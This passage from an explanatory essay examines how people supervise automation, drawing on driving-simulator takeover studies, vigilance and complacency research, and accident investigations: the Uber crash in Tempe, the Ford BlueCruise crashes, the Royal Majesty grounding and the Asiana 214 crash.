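seconds before the car would have crossed the edge, so their response time was $F - M$. When a failure left two seconds, they responded after about 0.95 seconds, with 1.05 to spare. When it left eight, they responded after about 4.8 seconds, with 3.2 to spare. Drivers therefore used up nearly two thirds of any extra time before they acted. One explanation is that people respond once the error they have seen adds up to a certain amount, which takes longer when the car drifts slowly.

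Drivers did well overall. In half of the trials, they also had to listen for certain letters and count them. Without this task, they always took over before the car left the lane. The car went off the road after a takeover in only nine trials across both conditions. The task cut the time drivers had left before the car would leave the lane by about 0.1 seconds, and with the same time left, they turned the wheel about 12% less than drivers without the task.

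The responses also varied a great deal. Differences between trials by the same driver accounted for about 61% of the spread, and differences between drivers for about 35%. This limits what selecting good drivers could achieve, because a driver who usually responds in time will sometimes be late.

Mole and colleagues then used these patterns to simulate new drivers, and counted a failure whenever a driver took over with less than half a second left. For a fault that would take the car out of its lane in two seconds, they predicted that 1.3% of undistracted drivers and 4.4% of those listening for letters would fail.

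But the participants knew that the automation would fail in every trial, and they had only the road to look at. Mole and colleagues therefore added one second to the response time, roughly the difference that earlier research had found between a person's first takeover and later ones. With this delay, the predicted failure rate rose above 75% for a car that stops turning on an ordinary bend.

The formula shows why. On a typical motorway bend such a car leaves its lane in 2.7 seconds, which gives the average driver a margin of about 1.3 seconds. A further second of delay reduces that to 0.3. On a rural road, where the car leaves its lane in 1.6 seconds, the average driver with the same delay would respond after the car had left the lane.

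The 75% figure depends heavily on that extra second, which comes from experiments with takeover requests, and on extending results from 18 miles an hour to motorway speeds. The simulator also lacked the movement and sound that might alert a real driver sooner. The figure is too uncertain to use as a forecast, but the margins are small enough that even a modest delay matters.

### Is a fast takeover a good one?

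Responding quickly helps when the correct action is obvious. In the Leeds experiment, the only thing to do was steer back towards the middle of the lane. For each of the four failures that participants met repeatedly, slower responses went with more drift and sharper steering. But when the driver has to choose between actions, responding quickly can make things worse. In Schnebelen's scene, a driver who immediately swerved left to avoid the stationary car could hit the car in the blind spot.

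*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) measured the speed and quality of takeovers separately. In a simulator at Delft University of Technology, 57 drivers each took over nine times. The nine scenarios combined three traffic densities (0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre) with three versions of a memory task, in which the driver watched a moving box and pressed a button when it returned to an earlier position. Each takeover request came seven seconds before the car would reach a crash ahead, and the driver had to change lane to get past.

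The researchers then trained a statistical model to predict each aspect of the takeover from the driver's age, experience and driving style. They checked how much the model's error fell when they added measures of situation awareness and when they added measures of spare capacity, which is the amount by which a driver's ability exceeds the task's demands. Both sets of measures combined questionnaire answers with records of where the driver looked. In the table, "n.s." means the change was not statistically significant.

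| What the model predicted | Change in error after adding situation awareness | Change in error after adding spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Time to press the takeover button | −9.2% | −2.8% (n.s.) |
| Time to look at the road | −9.7% | −1.2% (n.s.) |
| Time to first deliberate steering or braking | −5.6% | −11.8% |
| Sharpest steering | −3.4% (n.s.) | −10.0% |
| Peak acceleration | −0.7% (n.s.) | −13.9% |
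| Peak braking | −2.6% (n.s.) | −13.1% |
| Minimum time to collision | +0.8% (n.s.) | −3.0% (n.s.) |

How quickly drivers respond is a poor guide to how smoothly they then drive. Drivers who were alert and had been glancing at the road pressed the button and looked up sooner. How smoothly they drove afterwards depended more on their spare capacity, and drivers with less of it steered, accelerated and braked more sharply.

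Some of this pattern may come from the method. Drivers rated their own capacity after each takeover, so anyone who had just braked hard might well have reported struggling. The measures of spare capacity also included time spent looking at the mirrors during the takeover, and a difficult lane change involves more of that. Drivers' opinions of their own performance were not very reliable either, since those who checked the mirrors only briefly and were comfortable with risk tended to be more satisfied.

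Understanding the scene does seem to matter for the quality of a takeover. Liang and colleagues' measures of situation awareness partly captured alertness. Schnebelen and colleagues tested understanding more directly by asking drivers afterwards to mark on a diagram which vehicles had been around them and how fast they were going. Drivers who had avoided a collision scored modestly higher.

Other experiments distinguish more clearly between how quickly drivers react and how well they understand the situation. Schnebelen and colleagues describe one in which a harder task during automation did not change how long drivers took to put their hands on the wheel, but made the takeover worse. In two others, novices took over as quickly as experienced drivers but less well. People who practised takeovers in a car regained control faster than those who had only read instructions or followed a tutorial,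 but practice did not improve how they looked at the road.

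## Why do people assigned to watch automation stop watching?

People stop watching mainly because the machine can drive correctly for hours, so looking away almost never has consequences. In most takeover experiments a chime prompts the driver to look up, but a person supervising the car has to notice trouble unprompted. A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows in unusual detail how this supervision can fail, because cameras and computers recorded both the car and the person watching it.

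### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a main road. The car was driving itself at about 44 miles an hour. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat, with instructions to watch the road, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and take over in an emergency. The timeline below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

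| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Driving normally | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; software labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | New label: unknown object, not moving | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Label switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | New label: bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | New label: unknown object, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer round it | Looking down |
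| 1.2 | New label: bicycle, fully in the car's path; software registers an emergency and holds off braking | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Automation disengages | Steers left |
| 0 | Impact at 39 miles an hour | |

The software tracked the pedestrian for more than four seconds without predicting that she would cross the car's path. Whenever it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it had no movement to extrapolate from. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

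Uber had limited the software to braking at 7 metres per second squared, and to increasing braking by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Reaching full braking would have taken 1.4 seconds, and the car had 1.2 seconds. When a hazard called for more than these limits allowed, the software held off braking for one second. Uber wanted to avoid violent braking for false alarms, and expected the operator to use that second to take over. But nothing alerted her that the second had begun. When it ended, the software still did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it to do so only if that would prevent the collision.

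The operator began to steer 0.18 seconds after the alert, which is probably too soon to be a response to the sound. More likely, she was reacting to what she saw when she looked up. If so, she responded in about a second, much faster than the average in takeover experiments. But she had missed the five seconds before she looked up.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding. It subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop at full braking from the time left before impact. An attentive driver might not have seen her until the car came out of a bend, about 74 metres from her and 3.9 seconds before impact, which leaves a little under two seconds. Counting from the moment the radar detected her leaves 3.5 seconds.

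This calculation is slightly too strict, because a braking car covers less ground than one that keeps its speed. The car needed about 21 metres to stop, so at 44 miles an hour a driver could have waited about 2.7 seconds after the bend before braking fully. Even so, a driver who was watching but surprised could have taken most of that time to react. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

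Darkness was less of an obstacle than the car's video suggests. The pedestrian appears in the footage only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found visibility considerably better. In a police test, an officer driving the same car could see a similarly dressed colleague from 194 metres away, though the driver knew where to look.

### The operator's share and Uber's

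The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes. Footage from the inward-facing camera shows that the operator spent 34% of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at the 45-mile-an-hour limit to travel more than half a kilometre. It came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road.

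The operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no input from her. Her video service account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the automation because she was distracted by her phone.

Arizona prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber.

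Her inattention explains why she did not see the pedestrian, but other people's decisions had left no backup to prevent the crash. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Uber solved both problems within nine months of the crash.

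Volvo later simulated how its own system would have responded, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's speed and angle. The car would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started to brake 1.4 seconds before. Without any response from the driver, it avoided the pedestrian in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. It often avoided her without stopping, because slowing down gave her time to get clear.

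Volvo assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a constant speed, so the simulation is probably optimistic. The system's pedestrian detection was also designed for speeds up to 43 miles an hour, and the car was going slightly faster until the last moments. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

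In autumn 2017, Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Previously, one person watched the road while the other made notes on a laptop. Giving both jobs to one person with a tablet let Uber put more cars on the road. A second person might have seen the pedestrian, and would have made it much harder for the operator to watch television.

Supervisors could have seen the phone use in the camera footage, but they said they rarely reviewed it, and usually only after somebody reported a possible violation. Uber still identified 18 operators who broke its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Because nobody checked systematically, at least 18 operators broke the policy, and the share who used their phones is unknown.

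The operator in the crash was not among the 18. She had completed three weeks of training, driven the route 73 times in automated mode, and received an award for her performance in late 2017. Nothing in her file would have led Uber to expect this. A different operator might have changed what happened that night, but the 18 other cases suggest the problem would have come back.

### Watching for rare events

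The NTSB called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. This is a strong claim about one person, since plenty of people use phones while driving ordinary cars. Experiments provide stronger evidence that people who are trying to watch get worse at it over time and, separately, that people with something else to do shift their attention away from automation that seems to be working.

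The first finding dates from the 1940s, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand that moved one small step every second and to press a key whenever it moved two steps at once. The hand made twelve of these double jumps in each half-hour of a two-hour session. Watchers missed about 15% in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later one.

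Psychologists call the decline in watchers' performance over time the vigilance decrement, and they disagree about its cause. Some think sustained attention takes effort and tires people out. Others think the task offers so little stimulation that the mind wanders. Watchers also become more reluctant to report a signal once they learn how rare signals are, and this alone can raise the number of misses.

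Mackworth's percentages do not transfer directly to driving. A double jump is faint and brief, while a person crossing the road stays in view for several seconds. But Mackworth's watchers knew a signal would come every few minutes, and a test driver may go days without one.

Rarity seems to matter for road hazards too. The NTSB's later report on Ford cars, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), discusses two laboratory experiments that used short clips of driving. When half the clips contained a hazard, younger people needed only about a quarter of a second of video to judge 80% of clips correctly, and older people needed a little under half a second. In the other experiment, only 1% of clips contained a hazard, and people who saw the clips briefly missed 57% of the hazards, including sudden and obvious ones. The experiments had different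 designs, so we can't attribute the gap to rarity alone. But driving on an empty motorway at night is much closer to the 1% condition.

### When the automation seems to be working

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, tested what happens when people watching automation also have other work. In a simple flight simulation, participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed fuel by hand, while automation monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. Participants had to catch the faults it missed.

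In one study, participants did other tasks while watching gauges for faults that the automation missed. For some, the automation consistently handled either 87.5% or 56.25% of the faults. For others, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. Participants with the steady automation caught about 33% of the missed faults, while those with the changing automation caught about 82%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was their only task, participants caught nearly all the missed faults with either kind of automation.

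Suppose the automation handles a share $r$ of the faults and the person catches a share $d$ of the rest. The share that nobody catches is

$$(1 - r)(1 - d)$$

Steady automation that handled 87.5% of faults would leave about 8.4% of all faults uncorrected (0.125 × 0.67). The changing automation handled only about 72% of faults on average, but would leave about 5% uncorrected (0.28 × 0.18), because people watched it more closely. Steady automation at 56.25% would be the worst, leaving about 29% uncorrected. These figures are rough, since the 33% detection rate used for steady automation is an average across both steady groups.

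The experiment shows that people watch automation less when its reliability is steady, but it gives less evidence about whether high reliability has the same effect. The NTSB relies on other research for the effect of high reliability, which found that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. It also notes that complacency is weaker when the task is simple.

Operators could stop watching without being lazy, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an automated car needs its operator to step in once every 1,000 hours, and the operator looks away a third of the time. On average, a failure will coincide with looking away once every 3,000 hours, which is well over a year of full-time work. Until then, the car stays in its lane every time the operator glances at a phone, so the operator learns that looking away is safe. If engineers make the car ten times more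 reliable, the operator can go more than ten years before a failure happens while they are looking away.

Some researchers object to the word "complacency." Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that a person who seldom checks a reliable instrument may be dividing their attention sensibly, and is complacent only if they check less often than an ideal observer would. This is a fair point about a control room with dozens of gauges, but it does not justify a 26-second glance at a phone on a city street, where a hazard can appear in a few seconds and a mistake may harm a pedestrian.

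In Tempe, watching the road was almost the operator's whole job, and the 1993 participants did well under that condition. But they had nothing else to look at, and she had brought a second task with her. A half-hour laboratory session with no phones allowed cannot show how often people take up a second task when the job is dull and lasts for months.

### Drivers of Level 2 cars

The driver of a Level 2 car has the same job as the Uber operator, usually with no training and no supervisor. The NTSB had already investigated two Tesla crashes, at Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in January 2018, and found that driver inattention and overreliance on the automation were part of the probable cause of both.

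Its latest findings concern BlueCruise, a Ford system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways as long as they watch the road. In early 2024, two cars using it hit stationary vehicles at over 70 miles an hour and killed three people. Neither driver braked or steered.

In the first crash, in San Antonio, Texas, a Honda had stopped in the middle lane at night. The Ford driver had a clear line of sight to it for about twelve seconds. He was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen, and the car had warned him twice in the 30 seconds before the crash to look at the road. In the final five seconds he looked ahead for a total of either 0.4 seconds or about one second (the NTSB gives both figures). His last glance at the road lasted 0.2 seconds. A driver ahead of him had seen the Honda and changed lanes.

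During those five seconds, the car's driver-monitoring system rated him as attentive. It gave a warning after five seconds of looking away, but a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds reset the timer, so a driver could look away about 96% of the time without a warning. Glances that short don't help much. In an older simulator experiment on manual driving, which the NTSB cites, drivers who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took two seconds on average to respond to a hazard and crashed more often. Those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds on average and never crashed.

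The driver also had reason to expect the car to stop by itself, because it usually slowed for traffic ahead. But Ford had designed its cruise control so that, above 65 miles an hour, it did not slow for vehicles its sensors had never detected moving, because it might have braked for bridges and signs. The owner's manual did not mention this. The separate emergency braking system did not react to the Honda either.

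The second crash, in Philadelphia, is weaker evidence about automation because the driver might well have crashed in an ordinary car. She was doing about 72 miles an hour in a 45 zone, and the NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at about twice the legal limit. Her case does show how a driver can satisfy the monitoring system without watching the road. She appeared to be holding a phone above the steering wheel, and the system recorded her eyes as being on the road throughout the last five seconds before the crash.

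Crash investigations only look at cases where the person failed, so they can't show how often Level 2 drivers stop watching. Comparing crash rates is a better test. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, compared Nissan and BMW cars with Level 2 systems to the same or similar models with only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic braking. After allowing for other differences, it found that the crash rate was no lower with Level 2. Reduced attention may offset the benefit of steadier steering, but the result is equally compatible with Level 2 having little effect on steering or attention. The study covered only cars from 2013 to 2019.

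Crash counts by manufacturer are even harder to interpret. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla accounted for 2,439 of the Level 2 crashes reported to the US road-safety regulator, or about 85%, while most other manufacturers reported fewer than 32 each. Tesla learned of most of its crashes because its cars send it crash data automatically. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum. The NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many crashes, so the figures do not show that Tesla drivers watch less carefully than others.

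The regulator nevertheless stepped up an investigation of Tesla's system in spring 2026 that could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars, according to Condon (2026), *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*. The investigation began after crashes in which the system failed to alert drivers to take over in fog and other poor visibility. Tesla renamed the feature "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" after regulators and car experts complained that the old name misled drivers about the need to watch.

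Some crashes that look like monitoring failures have other causes. In June 2026 a Tesla left the road in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman in her home. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* (Shepardson, 2026) reports preliminary findings that he had engaged the software but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

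### Professional test drivers

The best evidence that people can watch automation well comes from the records of other test drivers. California required companies testing automated cars on its roads to report when the technology failed or the driver had to take over, and how long drivers took to respond after an alert. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed the early reports and found that drivers took an average of 0.83 seconds to respond, with similar times across companies. That is close to the roughly one second in the other manufacturers' reports described earlier.

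These figures can't show how often test drivers are paying attention. The times are measured from an alert, so they leave out hazards that the car doesn't recognise. If the car fails without an alert and the driver doesn't notice, the result is either a crash or no record. The companies also measured and reported the times themselves.

People watch automation best when it often needs their help, as early test cars did. Dixit and colleagues found that drivers responded more slowly as automated miles increased, and suggested that the drivers had come to trust the cars more. If so, drivers will respond more slowly in a mature system than they did in the early years of testing.

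An operator who takes over quickly may still respond badly. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in automated mode in the 18 months before the Tempe crash, most of which involved another vehicle hitting the test car. In one, the operator took over in time to avoid an oncoming vehicle but steered into a parked car.

The Tempe trip included an ordinary disengagement about 19 minutes before the crash. An alert sounded because the automation was switching off, and the operator took the wheel three seconds later. She recorded the event on the tablet, as her training required, and switched the automation back on. By then, the television show had been streaming for more than twenty minutes.

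## What happens when a crew does not know the automation has changed mode?

The Uber operator in Tempe knew that the car was driving itself. Crews sometimes lose track of whether the automation is in control, because most automated systems have several modes, settings in which the same controls and displays do different things. Mode confusion is a false belief about which mode a system is in, and so about what it will do. A simple example is typing a password without noticing that caps lock is on.

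The same mistake can be fatal on an aircraft. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) describes an Air Inter A320 that crashed into a mountainside near Strasbourg in 1992. The pilots wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the control unit was in a mode that treated their entry as a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute. At 150 knots, a 3.3-degree descent is a little under 900 feet a minute, so the aircraft descended almost four times as fast as they intended. The displays for the two modes looked nearly the same.

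In mode confusion, the automation can hand back a job, such as controlling speed, while the crew carry on as if it were still doing it. Sometimes the mode change removes a safeguard instead, as on Air France 447, when the flight controls switched to a control law without the usual protection against stalling. The two accidents below, one at sea and one in the air, both began with an ordinary mode change that worked as designed.

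### The Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. Its autopilot steered along a programmed track using positions from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after departure, the GPS antenna cable came loose at its connector. The cable ran across the roof of the bridge, where people could kick it or trip over it, but investigators never established why it came loose.

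The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. Dead reckoning of this kind takes no account of wind or current pushing the ship sideways. The receiver signalled the change in four ways, and all of them failed to reach the officers:

- **A chirp.** It lasted one second, and the receiver was in the chart room behind the bridge console, probably too far away for anyone to hear.
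- **Letters on the screen.** "SOL" (no valid satellite position) and "DR" (dead reckoning) appeared in characters much smaller than the position itself.
- **A switch for an external alarm.** The installer had not connected an alarm to it.
- **A code that marked the data as invalid.** The autopilot came from a different manufacturer, whose designers had not programmed it to check the code. They expected a failed GPS receiver to send blank or frozen positions.

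The map on the console therefore still showed the ship on its track, while an east-northeasterly wind was pushing it off course. The ship ended up about 17 nautical miles (31 kilometres) west of its track, an average sideways drift of half a knot, which is very hard to notice on a ship moving forward at 14 to 19 knots. The NTSB says the crew missed the error for more than 34 hours, which seems to count from departure. Counting from the first loss of the signal, it was about 33 and a half hours.

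Every hour the officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart was bound to agree with the map. The master checked the ship's progress by looking at both. For each plot, the officers had to read the screen that showed "SOL" and "DR". They knew what these letters meant, but all of them testified that they had not seen them.

The autopilot continuously calculated a dead-reckoning position and sounded a loud alarm if that position differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. But the GPS receiver was now dead reckoning too, from the same compass and speed readings, so the two positions could hardly differ. The alarm had usually gone off during earlier GPS problems, and the officers had come to treat silence as a sign that all was well. Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry, who studied cockpit automation, had warned in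 1980 that people come to rely on a backup alarm instead of the instrument it backs up.

The third check, a Loran-C receiver, was truly independent. It found the ship's position from radio stations on land and was accurate near the American coast. The autopilot could use either receiver but could not compare them. The chief officer testified that he compared them at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found their positions about a mile apart. If the drift was steady, the gap at 17:00 should have been about 14 miles. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two.

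The officers could have discovered the error that evening by looking outside. At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy that marks the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. The target was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the right one. Glare from the setting sun kept him from confirming it by eye, but he told the master that the ship had passed the entrance buoy. He had spent 30 of the previous 36 months on this bridge, so inexperience does not explain the mistake.

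The second officer took over at 20:00. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, which were on radio towers on Nantucket and not normally visible from the traffic lanes. Later they reported blue and white water dead ahead. He acknowledged the reports but did nothing. He told the master he had seen the next buoy when he had not, because the GPS showed the ship on track and he thought the radar might have missed the buoy. The depth alarm could have warned him up to 40 minutes before the grounding, but someone had left it at zero, the setting for harbours.

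At 22:25 the ship ran onto a shoal 10 miles east of Nantucket. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB concluded that the officers were "for all intents and purposes, sailing the map display".

### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 from Seoul approached San Francisco in clear weather. The captain flying it had only 33.5 hours in the 777, and the instructor beside him was supervising a trainee for the first time. The radio beam that normally guides aircraft down at the right angle was out of service, so the pilots had to manage the descent themselves. Five nautical miles from the runway, they were well above the correct path.

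The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) and Lacagnina (2014), in *Mismanaged Descent*, explain what happened next:

1. The pilot flying set 3,000 feet as the target altitude. This was the height to climb to if they abandoned the landing, and setting it at that stage was normal.
2. Less than a minute later he selected an autopilot mode called flight level change, expecting to descend faster. That mode takes the aircraft to the target altitude, which was now above it, so the aircraft began to climb and the autothrottle (the system that controls engine thrust) added power.
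3. He disconnected the autopilot, pulled the thrust levers back to idle and pushed the nose down.
4. Because he had moved the levers by hand, the autothrottle switched to a mode called HOLD. In HOLD, the levers stay wherever the pilot leaves them.

HOLD was not dangerous in itself. The autothrottle had also been in HOLD earlier in the descent, when the autopilot was controlling the speed by raising and lowering the nose. Once the pilot disconnected the autopilot, controlling the speed was up to the pilots alone. Cox, an NTSB investigator, explains that Boeing created HOLD so that pilots could adjust the thrust without disengaging the autothrottle.

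The aircraft had been going too fast, so at first the pilots wanted the speed to fall. At 500 feet, the aircraft was at its target speed of 137 knots and only slightly high. But the engines were still at idle, with their fans turning at 24% of rated speed when the approach needed about 56%, and the aircraft continued to slow. According to *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015), the instructor did not detect the low speed for about 17 seconds, and the pilot flying did not detect it for at least 24 seconds.

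Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 777-28EER HL7742, Saturday 6 July 2013* gives early timings that differ slightly from those in the final report. The aircraft passed 500 feet at 34 seconds before impact, and the thrust levers moved forward at 8 seconds before impact. Engines take several seconds to build up power from idle, and the aircraft slowed to 103 knots before its speed began to recover. The instructor called for a go-around (abandoning the landing and climbing away) with two or three seconds left. The tail hit the seawall in front of the runway. Three people died, all passengers, and 49 people were seriously injured.

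### What the pilot believed about speed protection

The pilot flying told investigators that he thought the autothrottle was "always working" and would keep the selected speed even after he moved the levers. He also thought it would guarantee a minimum safe speed. He had some reason to think this, because the 777 has a "wake-up" function that switches the autothrottle on and adds thrust if the aircraft gets too slow. An instructor had shown it to him in the simulator, and Informa Markets, a trade publisher, reports that he was "astonished" by it.

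The function does not work in HOLD, so the pilot would have had more protection if he had disconnected the autothrottle completely. *B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013*, a summary of the investigation, gives the NTSB's estimate that the function, if available, would have added power about 20 seconds before impact, which might have prevented the accident. The crew also nearly restored speed control unintentionally. With the autopilot off, switching off both flight directors (the displays that show pilots what pitch and bank to fly) puts the autothrottle back into speed mode. The pilots switched off each one, but the two were never off at the same time.

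A ground instructor at Asiana had warned a class that included this pilot about the exception. Other Asiana pilots and instructors also misunderstood the system. The US Federal Aviation Administration had required Boeing to put a warning about HOLD in the flight manual of the newer 787. The 777's autothrottle worked the same way, but its manual had no such warning.

The pilots probably also checked their speed less because they wrongly believed the automation was holding it. Participants in the complacency experiments likewise checked their gauges less when the automation was steady. The pilots were tired and busy too. The observer in the seat behind them called out the rate of descent three times, but nobody mentioned that the engines were idling.

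### Crew or design?

The NTSB included design in the probable cause of the Royal Majesty accident but listed it only as a contributing factor for Asiana 214. For the Royal Majesty, it cited the officers' overreliance on the automation, the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs, the cruise line's inadequate training, and deficiencies in the design of the bridge system. For Asiana 214, it found the probable cause was that the crew mismanaged the descent, unintentionally switched off the speed control, did not monitor the airspeed, and abandoned the landing too late. The contributing factors included the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, poor documentation, poor training and fatigue.

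According to the broadcaster GBH (2014), Asiana accepted that its crew had failed to monitor the speed but argued that the autothrottle should have maintained it in HOLD mode. AIN's *Asiana 214* reports that the board's hearing also covered the manufacturer's confusing documentation of the autothrottle and some Asiana instructors' poor understanding of it.

Watching the airspeed on final approach is one of the most basic parts of flying, and the rules required a go-around at 500 feet whatever the autothrottle was doing. But several people at the same airline held the same false belief, so replacing this pilot would not have removed the risk. The NTSB also asked the Federal Aviation Administration to review how the 777 controls airspeed, and asked Boeing to develop a way for its large aircraft to keep a safe speed in any phase of flight.

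### The two accidents step by step

| Step | Royal Majesty | Asiana 214 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A loose cable switched the GPS to dead reckoning | The pilot moved the thrust levers by hand, which switched the autothrottle to HOLD |
| What the displays showed | Small letters in the chart room; a normal map at the console | The new mode on the pilots' instruments, with the falling speed |
| What the crew believed | The position came from satellites | The autothrottle was controlling the speed |
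| Time available | About 33.5 hours | Little more than a minute after the mode change |
| Discovery | After the ship grounded | About 8 seconds before impact |

The Asiana aircraft's speed fell below target about 34 seconds before impact, and added power might still have saved it about 20 seconds before impact. If we count from when the speed fell below target, the pilots had roughly 14 seconds to notice and respond. Most drivers in the takeover experiments would have intervened well within that time, but a chime usually alerted them to take over.

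The Royal Majesty's officers had over a hundred times as long as most people would need to walk to the chart room and compare two receivers. The extra time did not help because they had no reason to think they faced a deadline. Having time to respond is only useful to someone who knows, or at least suspects, that they have to act.

A mode indication at the ship's console, or an alarm that kept sounding until someone silenced it, would very likely have alerted the officers within the first hour. The Asiana pilots' display already showed the mode and highlighted it for ten seconds, but none of the three people in the cockpit noticed it.

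### What pilots know about modes

Missing a mode change is common among pilots, and so are gaps in their knowledge of what the modes do. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, brought together a survey and an experiment on how airline pilots use the flight management system, the computer that plans and flies the route. Their survey of more than a hundred Boeing 737 pilots gave results similar to Wiener's earlier survey of Boeing 757 pilots, in which more than half were still surprised by the automation at times and about a fifth said it had modes or features they didn't understand.

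In the experiment, 20 airline pilots flew a simulated trip with events chosen to test their knowledge of the system. They handled routine tasks well and had trouble mostly in unusual situations with little time. For example, when they had to abandon a take-off at low speed, most pulled back the thrust levers without disconnecting the autothrottle, which would then have pushed the levers forward again. Some pilots knew a rule when asked directly but did not apply it in flight. That might also explain why the classroom warning did not help the Asiana pilot.

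In a later study, ten captains and ten first officers from two American airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400, made a simulated one-hour flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. Researchers tracked their eyes during the flight and tested their understanding of the automation afterwards (Mumaw, 2000). Sarter, Mumaw and Christopher Wickens reported in 2007 that the pilots looked far more at basic readings such as speed and altitude than at the mode display. They often failed to check modes they had selected themselves or to notice automatic mode changes. Even when they looked at the mode display, they did not always work out what it implied for the aircraft.

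Pilots fill some of these gaps on the job. Rosenkrans cites a 2012 study in which 60% of pilots did not feel comfortable with their understanding of the automation until they had flown passengers for about three months. The pilots estimated that 42% of what they knew about it came from that experience. The Asiana captain had made eight flights in the 777.

These studies are good evidence that pilots often lose track of modes, but they provide little evidence of how dangerous this is. The researchers deliberately chose situations in which pilots were likely to struggle, and twenty people is a small sample. If pilots miss mode changes this often and nearly every flight lands safely, missing one is rarely enough to cause an accident. Usually the mode makes no difference at that moment, or someone notices the speed.

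### Does "mode confusion" explain anything?

Some researchers doubt that terms like "mode confusion" explain accidents at all. In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel criticised "complacency" and "loss of situation awareness". They argued that such terms replace one broad label with another instead of breaking the problem into measurable parts, that no observation could prove them wrong, and that people apply them too widely. "Mode confusion" is open to the same criticism. If the crash is our only evidence that a crew was confused about the mode, then confusion does not explain the crash.

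Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 with a defense of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. Much of their argument also applies to mode confusion, though they did not defend it specifically. Researchers can measure these states separately from the outcome, make predictions that may turn out to be false, and use the results to choose between remedies. For example, an experimenter can freeze a simulator, as in tests of situation awareness, and ask the pilot which mode is active, and the pilot may answer wrongly even on a flight where nothing goes wrong.

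I think the criticism is right about careless uses of the term and wrong about Asiana 214.

The investigators had evidence of the pilot's belief besides the crash itself. He described it in interviews, colleagues who had never crashed shared it, and it was wrong in a specific way that anyone could check against the autothrottle's design. It also explains why an experienced captain left the engines at idle while the speed fell below his target.

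The term fits the Royal Majesty less well. The officers had a coherent picture of the ship's position, based on what the console showed them. "Confusion" implies that their thinking was muddled, when the main problem was that the only indication of the mode was in another room. A false belief about the GPS also does not explain everything the second officer did. He may have thought the ship was on track, but he knew he had not seen the buoy when he told the master that he had.

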